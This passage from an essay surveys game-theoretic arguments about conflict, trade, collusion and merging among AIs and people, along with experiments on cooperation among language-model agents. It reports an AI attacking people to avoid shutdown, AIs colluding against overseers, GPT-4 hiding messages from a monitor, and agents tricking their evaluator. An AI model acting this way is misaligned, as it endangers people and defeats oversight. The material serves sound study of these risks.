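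A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent. The current AI can't pursue its own goals in its spare time, as an employee can, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns. It should therefore expect the company to shut it down or retrain it, which gives it a reason to disempower people first. The company benefits from a shutdown, but everyone is exposed to the AI's retaliation.

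The article represents this situation with the following payoffs:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting the AI counts. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get from peace. These numbers are made up, and the result depends only on how they rank. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

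If these payoffs are right, laws that punish AIs for violence would achieve little, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose people can still make the AI work for them but have to treat it less harshly, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a war, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

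This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The arrangement also fails if the payoffs are slightly different. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people and an obedient AI would have 3,999 to divide, but the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, since everything the right gives it comes at people's expense.

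### Contracts, property and lawsuits

Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that let both sides gain. They would allow AIs to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already do. A contract changes the payoffs of the sale, because a court can make the cheat pay:

| | No contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | Cheat 5, victim 0 | 2 each, after damages and legal costs |
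| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

With a contract, neither party has a reason to cheat, because each gets 3 instead of 2 by being honest if the other side is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side cheats.

Salib and Goldstein have in mind ordinary deals between people and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. A court could enforce each deal, and there might eventually be billions of them. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy each other, because none would be left to punish the winner. The AI would need property rights so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue so that nobody could extort favourable terms by threatening to damage it, as the Inquisition did to merchants.

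In Salib and Goldstein's model, each deal gives each side 3 units. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 units, more than it could have got from a surprise attack. They conclude that trading would then be the best plan for both.

They support this with evidence about human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are good evidence that trade can calm relations between groups of people, but none of those groups could replace the others with machines.

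### How much trade would be enough?

The figure of 1,667 deals ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that including it would, in general, just mean that more deals were necessary. But sometimes no number of deals is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per deal, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.99), or 300, far below 5,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. Parties that trade often could meet this condition more easily. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 per year would need only 167 deals a year.

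A more serious problem is that an attack in this model brings the AI a total of 5,000 whenever it happens, as if the AI then lost everything it had earned by trading. A real AI could trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack, giving up only future trade. People would also be richer by then, so it would have more to take.

Even when future trade is valuable, both sides may attack out of fear. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will but not otherwise. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it should trade only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that people will keep the peace. If trade is worth 9,000, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure.

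Salib and Goldstein think law could provide some of that assurance. They suggest granting rights early, while people could still make AIs work for nothing, because giving up that advantage is better evidence of good intentions than a promise. They also think people could take the rights back. If AIs did something terrifying, Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite against the AIs and the rights would not get in the way. Being able to take the rights back makes an early grant safer for people, but it gives AIs less reason to rely on the grant.

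### The AIs that the argument leaves out

All of this applies to AIs of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein think rights would make little difference to the danger from weaker systems, which people can control anyway. They also set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity with almost no loss to themselves and would gain nothing by trading with it. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are that strong.

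Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to belong in this group. It would need to win quickly and with little effort, without damaging the resources it wanted, and before people could destroy them. It would also need to have no use for human work. Like Smith, they think people could keep a comparative advantage if computing power was the AI's scarcest resource, but not if energy was.

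People could try to keep an AI out of this group by making an attack do more harm to the AI itself. One of the article's suggestions is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. But such a system would restrain the AI because of the damage people could do, and it would work just as well if people and the AI never traded.

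### Would property make AIs more dangerous?

An AI that can earn money can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Rights meant to keep a moderately powerful AI peaceful might therefore help it become strong enough to ignore them. Even *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that supports letting AIs own themselves and make contracts, says it appears risky to give rights to AIs that show signs of conflicting goals.

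Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, rights delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war more dangerous if the AI used the time to become overwhelmingly strong.

Their reply depends on how likely war would be if AIs had no rights. Suppose an AI with rights keeps the peace unless it grows strong enough to be sure of winning, and then attacks. If war would be certain without rights, and people would lose half the time, rights make people safer when the AI's chance of growing that strong is below 50 per cent. But if an AI without rights would attack only 40 per cent of the time, and people would still lose half of those wars, their chance of losing without rights is only 20 per cent. Rights then help only if the AI's chance of growing that strong is below 20 per cent.

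To reduce that chance, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fines would depend on how far an offence helped the AI towards dominance, since the early steps might harm nobody. Fines could deter an AI that owned property because it would have something to lose.

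These duties are sensible, but they work only if a government can detect violations and collect the fines. As Mohseni warned, enforcement would have to keep working after the AI could outthink the enforcers. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs more than Salib and Goldstein's article does, including permanent ownership of their own weights and of the computers they need to exist. That ownership would make it harder for regulators to stop an AI that broke the rules. *Against Coercion* predicts that AIs would stay loyal partly because the same rules would protect them from one another.

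### Promises in code

A court acts after someone has broken a promise, but software might let a party prove beforehand that it will keep one. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes his solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise.

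With the payoffs from the sale, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats, and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*, and it works even if the players meet only once. But one extra blank line in either program would make both players cheat.

Oesterheld proposes a sturdier program. With a small probability, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would treat it, then responds in kind. This resembles tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. The small probability of cooperating outright stops the programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*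 generalises the method so that it can also work for three or more players.

Other programs cooperate only if they can find a mathematical proof that their opponent will too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) replaces the proof with a language model's judgement of what the opponent's code means. This is more practical, but the judgement could be wrong.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The framework in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) also allows programs that ignore their opponent. Two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, because neither player would gain by changing alone. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games, so readable code doesn't raise the limit on what a much weaker party can get.

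This method could bind a real AI only if the code that people read determined what the AI did. Today's language models fit poorly because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of promises. People would also need to know that the AI was running the program they had inspected, could not replace that program later, and had not built a second AI to do what it had promised not to do. The AI could not check people's promises in the same way, because people have no source code for it to read.

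Narrower promises are easier to secure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that make payments automatically. One agent could commit to paying another under certain conditions, and the other could check the commitment before doing any work. Some commitment devices have loopholes. For example, if a promise depends on changing an agent's weights so that it will take a certain action, its user can escape it by shutting the agent down.

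Even a mathematical proof that an agent will keep its promise rests on assumptions. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a guarantee about payments holds only if the payment service enforces its own limits on charges. The parties can agree in advance who is responsible if an assumption fails and set aside a deposit to cover the loss. But compensation does not prevent the failure, and it would not help anyone the failure killed.

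A deposit would deter a strong AI only if it was worth more than the AI could gain by breaking its word. If the AI could gain 5,000 units by robbing people, it would have to deposit more than 5,000 somewhere it couldn't reach. But an AI that could take everything else could probably take the deposit too, unless the holder was about as strong as the AI.

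## Would several powerful agents protect weaker ones?

Several AIs of similar power could hold one another to their promises much better than people could hold any of them. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each control 45 units of resources. Either could badly damage the other, so neither expects to win a war without heavy losses. Each may also have something to sell, such as a better chip design. An AI that cheated would lose a valuable trading partner and might start a war, so each can believe the other's promises to trade even if neither cares about the other.

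A third party may still be in danger. What happens to people depends on what A and B can do together and on what either can do with people's help.

### Two AIs and ten units

Suppose people hold another 10 units, for 100 in all, and their willing cooperation would add 2 more. If the AIs act together, they can take the people's 10 units. If only one AI sides with people and it can't defend their holdings against the other, it secures its own 45 units and the 2 from their cooperation. If it can defend them, it and the people secure 55 between them, assuming the defence uses up the extra 2.

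| Who acts together | Neither AI can defend people | Only A can | Either can |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| People alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and people | 47 | 55 | 55 |
| B and people | 47 | 47 | 55 |
| Everyone | 102 | 102 | 102 |

A division of the 102 units is stable if no group could leave and secure more than the division gives its members. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the *core*. If xᵢ is what party i receives and v(S) is what a group S can secure by itself, a division of the whole total is in the core when

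sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every group S.

If neither AI can defend people, A and B can secure 100 units together without people. They will leave any arrangement that gives them less, so people can have at most 2 of the 102 units available. An arrangement that gives each AI 50 and people 2 is stable, but so is one that gives each AI 51 and people nothing. People started with 10 units, so they lose at least 8 even though the AIs are evenly matched and at peace.

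In the core, no party gets more than the others would lose if it left. People could therefore keep more if robbing them were destructive. If the AIs destroyed 4 units while robbing people, they could secure only 96 without them, and the most people could keep would rise from 2 units to 6.

If either AI can defend people, no division is stable. A stable division would have to give A and B at least 100 units between them, A and people at least 55, and B and people at least 55. These minimums add up to 210, which counts each share twice. Meeting them all would therefore take 105 units, but only 102 are available.

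Suppose A and B agree to split 100 units evenly and leave people nothing. A can do better by offering people 3 and keeping 52. B, left with 45, then offers people 5 and keeps 50. Now A has only 45, so it offers B 52 and keeps 48, which again leaves people with nothing. Each AI sometimes gains by allying with people, but people can't count on either of them.

Slightly weaker protection would make people safer but leave them with only a small share. If an alliance with people secured 52 instead of 55, the only stable division would give each AI 50 and people 2.

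People gain much less if only A can defend them. Stable divisions then exist, giving A between 53 and 55 units, B between 45 and 47, and people at most 2. No rival competes with A to ally with people, so A keeps most of the value of its protection. A balance of power protects weaker agents only if they can tip it and both sides could use their help. The people Thompson describes, who can flee to a rival AI, are in a similar position.

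*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions playing AIs against each other but says such interactions are difficult to formalise. It also drops the assumption that people act as one party. Several human groups might bid for an AI's allegiance, and one group might unleash an AI against another. An AI might also promise half the people a share of what the other half own. The paper suggests remedies including international agreements, checks on AI systems and off-switches that several parties monitor together.

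### Would the AIs merge?

People can tip the balance only while A and B remain separate. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with missed deals because each has private information. If they merge, they avoid some of this but have to make managers and staff serve the new owners. Dai thinks AIs could escape that second burden. They could build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then hand over all their information and property to it:

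joint goal = w × (A's goal) + (1 − w) × (B's goal).

The two AIs would have to bargain over the weight w, so the stronger one would presumably get more weight.

Suppose A wants digits of pi, B wants stamps, and each spends 10 of its 45 units on guarding against the other, leaving 35 for its goal. A merged AI doesn't need these guards, so it can spend all 90 units on the two goals. If every doubling of resources is worth the same to each goal, the merged AI divides its resources in proportion to the goals' weights. With a weight w of 0.6 on pi, pi gets 54 units and stamps get 36, so even B's goal gets more than the 35 units it had before.

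The weights work differently if each extra unit is worth as much as the last and both goals take the same resources to pursue. The merged AI then spends all 90 units on whichever goal has the larger weight. B would refuse a weight of 0.4 because its goal would get nothing, so the AIs would have to build a fixed division into the joint goal or draw lots.

Merging could be disastrous for anyone left out. If the joint goal gives people no weight, they also can no longer play A and B off against each other. When either AI can defend people, A and B can't rely on an agreement to rob people, because people can always tempt one of the AIs to break it. A merger would remove that temptation, which gives the AIs another reason to merge. Even if the joint goal gave people a weight of 0.02, they would get 2 per cent of the resources in the proportional case and might get nothing in the other.

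Dai concludes that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton. He also considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so, and there would be no third party once only two blocs were left. The process might therefore stop at two blocs, as in the example.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also suggests that AIs might avoid wasteful competition by building one successor for their combined goals or by fusing their minds. But it says a single AI could plausibly use an early lead to dominate the others, leaving none to merge with.

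### Checking the other side's goals

Dai's argument depends on the AIs being able to verify the new AI. He thinks they could check it while building it, which seems easier to him than proving what code an existing AI is running. They could also build it where both could watch, and transfer their property to it a little at a time so that neither would risk much at any step. But if A had hidden a flaw in the new AI's goal, B might not discover it until after the last transfer.

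The AIs' goals might also not be in a form they could average. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, which are formulas that score every outcome. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. This is a good reason to doubt that systems like today's could merge, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a merger in the long term, because AIs that were very good at research might learn to read neural networks or design successors with goals that were easier to check.

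AIs that already wanted the same things might not need to merge. A contributor to the discussion *Why not wait on AI risk?* thinks rival factions may never form, because all the AIs could be copies of one model or come from similar training. Two AIs with the same goal would gain little from bidding against each other for people's help.

### Hanson's retirement plan

Hanson expects many separate agents to keep competing and trading under law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 blog post, he compares preparing for a future with very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. He argues that if robots keep the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on the income from what they own.

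*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) describes one such world in detail. Its workers are *ems*, computer models of scanned human brains. There are trillions of them, most copied from fewer than a thousand people, and a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Humans own most of the land outside the em cities and live on their investments. The ems could easily buy this land, but they care about it only enough to make sure their cities have energy, raw materials and cooling.

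In Hanson's picture, people also have allies in retired ems. After a career that feels like a century or two, an em's mind becomes less flexible and it retires to a slower life. Retired ems would fear war and revolution as much as people do, so they would help people keep society stable. Working ems might support them too, if they expected to retire themselves. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with an improved version has no such reason to protect retirees.

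Hanson considers war and revolution the main long-run risk. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would go through 500 years of history in six months. If they had a revolution that abolished old property rights every 500 em years, people's pensions would probably not last long.

This protection depends on robots using "the same law" for people as for themselves. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. People would then have no existing law to protect them.

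Separate AIs would have more use for law than a single AI would, but they might leave people out of it. Suppose three AIs hold 30 units each, people hold 10, and any two AIs can rob the third. Any of the AIs could be the one robbed, so all three have reason to accept a rule against taking property. A rule that protects only those who can fight back would serve them just as well and let them share the people's 10 units. They would have a reason to include people only if excluding them made the rule harder to enforce among the AIs.

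Hanson's own post gives wild animals as an example of weak creatures outside the law. They don't obey human laws and are hard to form productive relationships with, so he thinks people only claim to value them. People could at least obey the AIs' laws and understand contracts, which may make them easy enough to include. But that would give the AIs little reason to hold back if they later wanted the land.

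Mohseni groups Hanson's proposal with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that AIs will stay subordinate because people set their goals. Both expect people to do well without depending on the AIs' goodwill. In Mohseni's model, that works only while people have leverage, so Hanson's proposal depends on who enforces the law and whether the enforcer still needs people.

Dai's later post raises a further problem for people who want to keep control of their AIs. An AI that lets its owner shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that doesn't, because the owner could interfere with the joint goal. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, controllable AIs would be at a disadvantage. This would add to the selection pressure in Mohseni's model, where AI variants that give less away spread faster.

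### Three ways groups of AIs go wrong

A world of many AIs can also fail in ways that have little to do with robbing people deliberately. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish between

- *miscoordination*, when agents with the same goal fail to work together;
- *conflict*, when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that some of them could improve without making the others worse off;
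- *collusion*, when agents cooperate although others need them to compete.

Two self-driving cars may both want to let an ambulance through and still block it because one pulls over to the left and the other to the right. Hammond and colleagues expect problems like this to shrink as AIs get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Because the cars share a goal, one can announce what it will do, and the other has no reason to doubt it.

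Greater ability doesn't remove the causes of conflict. A buyer can't just take a seller's word that a used car is in good condition, and the same problem arises with claims about military strength. Making both parties cleverer doesn't change that, and it may make the seller a better liar. Hammond and colleagues therefore trace many bargaining failures to incentives rather than lack of skill. They think AIs could still have some advantages, such as being able to reveal private information only after getting a guarantee that the other side won't use it against them.

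Conflict between AIs could be very bad for people even if neither AI meant to harm them. *Why not wait on AI risk?* suggests that an AI would have an advantage in a war if it didn't have to worry about collateral damage to humans. For example, an AI that cared about people might refuse to bomb a data centre in a city, and a rival that knew this could keep its computers there.

When agents collude, greater skill can make things worse for everyone outside the group. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Drivers could still choose between separate stations, but that choice gives them little protection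 when every station charges more.

Similar AIs might cooperate without any agreement. Some decision theorists argue that if another agent thinks as you do, you should expect it to make the same choice. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale without courts, each side gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. An AI that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q from honesty and q + 5(1 − q) from cheating, so honesty has the higher expected payoff when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. But if AIs reason this way, copies of one model could cooperate against people without a contract or any communication.

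### Drexler's specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes organising powerful AI as many services instead of one agent with its own aims. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how this could work for a large project. Some systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out its steps, and others monitor budgets and results. Drexler compares the arrangement to a large organisation, which can do things that no individual member could.

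The systems might unite against the people they work for, and they would have a strong reason to do so if they would all do better by cooperating. Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for them. He thinks collusion is easier among a few actors with similar histories and goals who can communicate freely and see what the others do over many rounds. It is harder when there are many different actors, their communication is restricted, and a single defector can expose the plot.

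As more systems learn of a secret plot, each has more reason to report it, even if they mostly trust each other. Suppose a system gets 3 units if everyone keeps the plot secret, nothing if another system reveals it, and 1 unit for certain if it reports the plot first. If it thinks each of the others will independently keep quiet with probability 0.95, the expected value of silence is 2.85 units with one other system. With 22 others, it falls to 0.97 units, so the system does better to report.

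This calculation fails if the systems are copies that all decide alike, because adding more copies doesn't raise the risk that one will expose the plot. Drexler therefore wants systems with different training, knowledge and objectives. He also favours fixed models that treat each problem as new. Such systems can't reward each other for having kept quiet earlier, so they lack the repeated dealings that could hold a plot together.

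Drexler points out that many of these choices are also good engineering, since varied critics find more mistakes. But companies may want systems that remember past work and talk to each other, and restricting communication can be difficult. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

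If the design works, it will be because people assign the tasks, choose the plans and can replace any system that misbehaves. Its success wouldn't show that independent AIs with their own property would protect people from other AIs. Someone could also build an AI that isn't organised this way. Drexler accepts this and argues that safety also requires strong defences against whatever careless or malicious people build.

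### How much should AIs know about each other?

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a recent theoretical paper, studies how collusion depends on what AIs can learn about one another. It extends games in which programs read each other's code to cases where they have only partial information. For example, a program might be able to question its opponent without seeing how it works, or might know only that the same company made them both. The paper treats this information as something a designer can control.

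Its experiments use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation represents collusion, for instance between two AIs that are supposed to report each other's misconduct. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time. These are small games with a fixed set of programs, so they show how transparency can affect collusion, but not how often real systems would collude.

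The paper relates this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the reports it cites, agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Classical game theory doesn't easily explain such sacrifice by self-interested players.

These results create a dilemma about whether to let AIs inspect each other. Inspection makes it easier for them to trade and keep the peace, but also to collude or merge. Without it, they are more likely to misjudge each other's strength and fight, and people may get hurt. A designer could let human overseers see more of each AI than the AIs see of one another. That would be hard to maintain if the AIs did business together, because each would have commercial reasons to ask the other to reveal more.

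## Do today's AI agents share resources?

The arguments so far mostly concern AIs that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already put groups of language models into games where each player gains by taking more and everyone loses if they all do. If cleverness leads to cooperation, stronger models should do better in these games, but they have done better in only some of them and much worse in others.

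### A lake that can run out

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The five catches happen at once, and each agent then sees what the others took. The agents then talk in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. A group succeeds if its stock lasts 12 months.

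If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each catches 15, only 25 remain, and these grow back to 50. That isn't enough for each agent to catch 15 tons again the next month, and if they try, they empty the lake. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource from running out in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6 and GPT-4 in only 1. Most of the other models never succeeded, and the smallest used everything up in the first month.

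Piatti and colleagues attribute this to weaker models failing to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Models that scored better on separate tests of the arithmetic and of predicting what others would take also sustained the resource for longer. Groups lasted four months longer on average when the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory: if everyone takes more than a certain amount, there will be less next month. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the largest amount they could safely take, so they may have done better only because they no longer had to calculate it.

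Conversation helped too. The better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk. But their agreements were fairly fragile. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

More capable models clearly did better in GovSim, but the game rewards foresight as well as generosity, since even a selfish agent benefits from leaving enough fish for the next month.

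### Newer models and unequal power

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave newer models a harsher version of the lake. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings is eliminated. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played five times each. When fish were plentiful, 21 of the 40 groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving. GPT-4o succeeded about as often in 2024, but the rules differ too much for a fair comparison.

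Rehm then let the agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The number of successful groups rose to 30 out of 40, but the improvement was not statistically significant after he corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws hardly helped, and only 1 of 40 groups succeeded. Agents often proposed exiling a member so that the rest could eat. But across all levels of scarcity, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the exile laws that came with a preview naming the victim.

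Two changes each raised the number of successes under severe scarcity from 1 to 11. When the models could reason at length before proposing laws and voting, all 11 successful groups survived by removing someone. When the groups instead started with a reserve of 100 units, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent is more powerful than the rest. Four agents shared a pool of $120, and whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to the original $120. When all four had equal power, GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 each kept the pool going for 12 rounds in all five runs. Borah then made one agent a "king", who moved last and could take everything the others had left. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in all five runs, but o3 did so in only two and GPT-5 in none, with GPT-5's pools lasting 3.8 rounds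 on average.

A selfish king has good reason to limit what he takes in this game. An agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes, and all four agents earn a quarter of a point each for every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns 5 points for that and 15 for the $60 left in the pool, and the pool refills. He can earn 20 points a round this way, or 240 over the game. If he takes all $75, he gets 25 points once and nothing afterwards.

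Olson's settled bandit would therefore protect this pool until the last round and then empty it. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did much the same, taking little at first and a large share in the final round. The kings that ruined their pools early left both themselves and everyone else worse off. So a powerful AI might fail to restrain itself even when restraint would benefit it, which weakens any argument that relies on its self-interest. But the result comes from five runs per model, and a more far-sighted model might not make this mistake.

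### Does more reasoning mean less sharing?

In a *public-goods game*, players choose whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used groups of four in which each player started with 100 points. They doubled all contributions and divided the total equally among the four players. A player who contributed 100 points therefore got only 50 back from that contribution, but if all four contributed 100, each ended up with 200.

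Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which produce a long chain of working before they answer. Each model played a single round 100 times. The table gives the number of times it contributed:

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
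| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

The models in these pairs may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps before choosing. Its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. In one trial, its last step was to consider uncertainty and secure its own interest, although the instructions had not told it to be selfish.

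They also ran ten-round games without telling the models the number of rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. But GPT-4o then contributed less, and in groups with two of each model, the contribution rate ended below 50 per cent.

Li and Shirado suggest one possible explanation, that training on human feedback teaches models to be generous, while reasoning methods draw partly on programs people built to win contests such as poker. A simpler explanation is that careful reasoning about a single round shows that a player ends up with more by keeping its points. But that doesn't explain why o1 also did badly over ten rounds, when it could have gained by encouraging the others to contribute.

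In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game that allowed rewards and punishments. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, each receiving 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one group, members could pay a token to give another member one token or take three away. Most models played the game five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting played only once because of the expense.

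Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the original human experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 and usually chose the group without punishment, so punishment could have little effect on it. The non-reasoning models cooperated with very little punishment. They rewarded each other more often than they punished, whereas people had done the opposite.

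Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of reasoning the models use. Agents that cooperated more over time usually justified their choices by the good of the group, and agents that cooperated less cited their own payoffs. But the experiment doesn't show that cooperation falls steadily as reasoning increases, because o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings (9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high), though the last figure comes from a single run.

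### Selfish instructions and free help

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between ordinary and reasoning models had largely disappeared, because both now behaved selfishly. It tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game, and repeated each combination of players three times. In single rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller Qwen model nearly always refused to cooperate, with or without extended reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated fairly often.

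But Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. Refusing to cooperate was the right way to follow that instruction, so their result is weak evidence of what the models would do without it. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models a goal.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested AI models in a game where agents lost nothing by sharing information. Ten copies of a model held different pieces of information, and each needed pieces from the others to finish its tasks. The instructions told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Each of eight models played five games of 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as a program that always helped, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent, although the weaker o3-mini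 completed 50 per cent. Across the eight models, general ability was almost unrelated to performance in the game.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, which showed that it could do the work. When software made all the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15 per cent. It often wrote about information as something to bargain with, and in one private note it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". The game had no market, and bargaining only delayed everyone.

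Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld help. The evidence is good for o3 but weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests, possibly because it had trouble handling so many.

When agents earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they sent, o3's output nearly tripled, although it was still only about half the maximum. Spelling out the steps (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit finished work) raised o3's output by 83 per cent.

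### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues also tested rules that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. One was a contract, which can remove the reward for cheating by making the cheater pay the victim, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale.

A mediator can have a similar effect. Players may let it choose for them, and it could promise to cooperate only if every player has let it choose. Under the other rules, players either faced the same partner repeatedly, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, or changed partners and could see one another's records.

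The next table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0 if nobody cooperates to 1 if everybody does. The last column shows this share after 1,000 simulated steps in which models that earned more points became more common.

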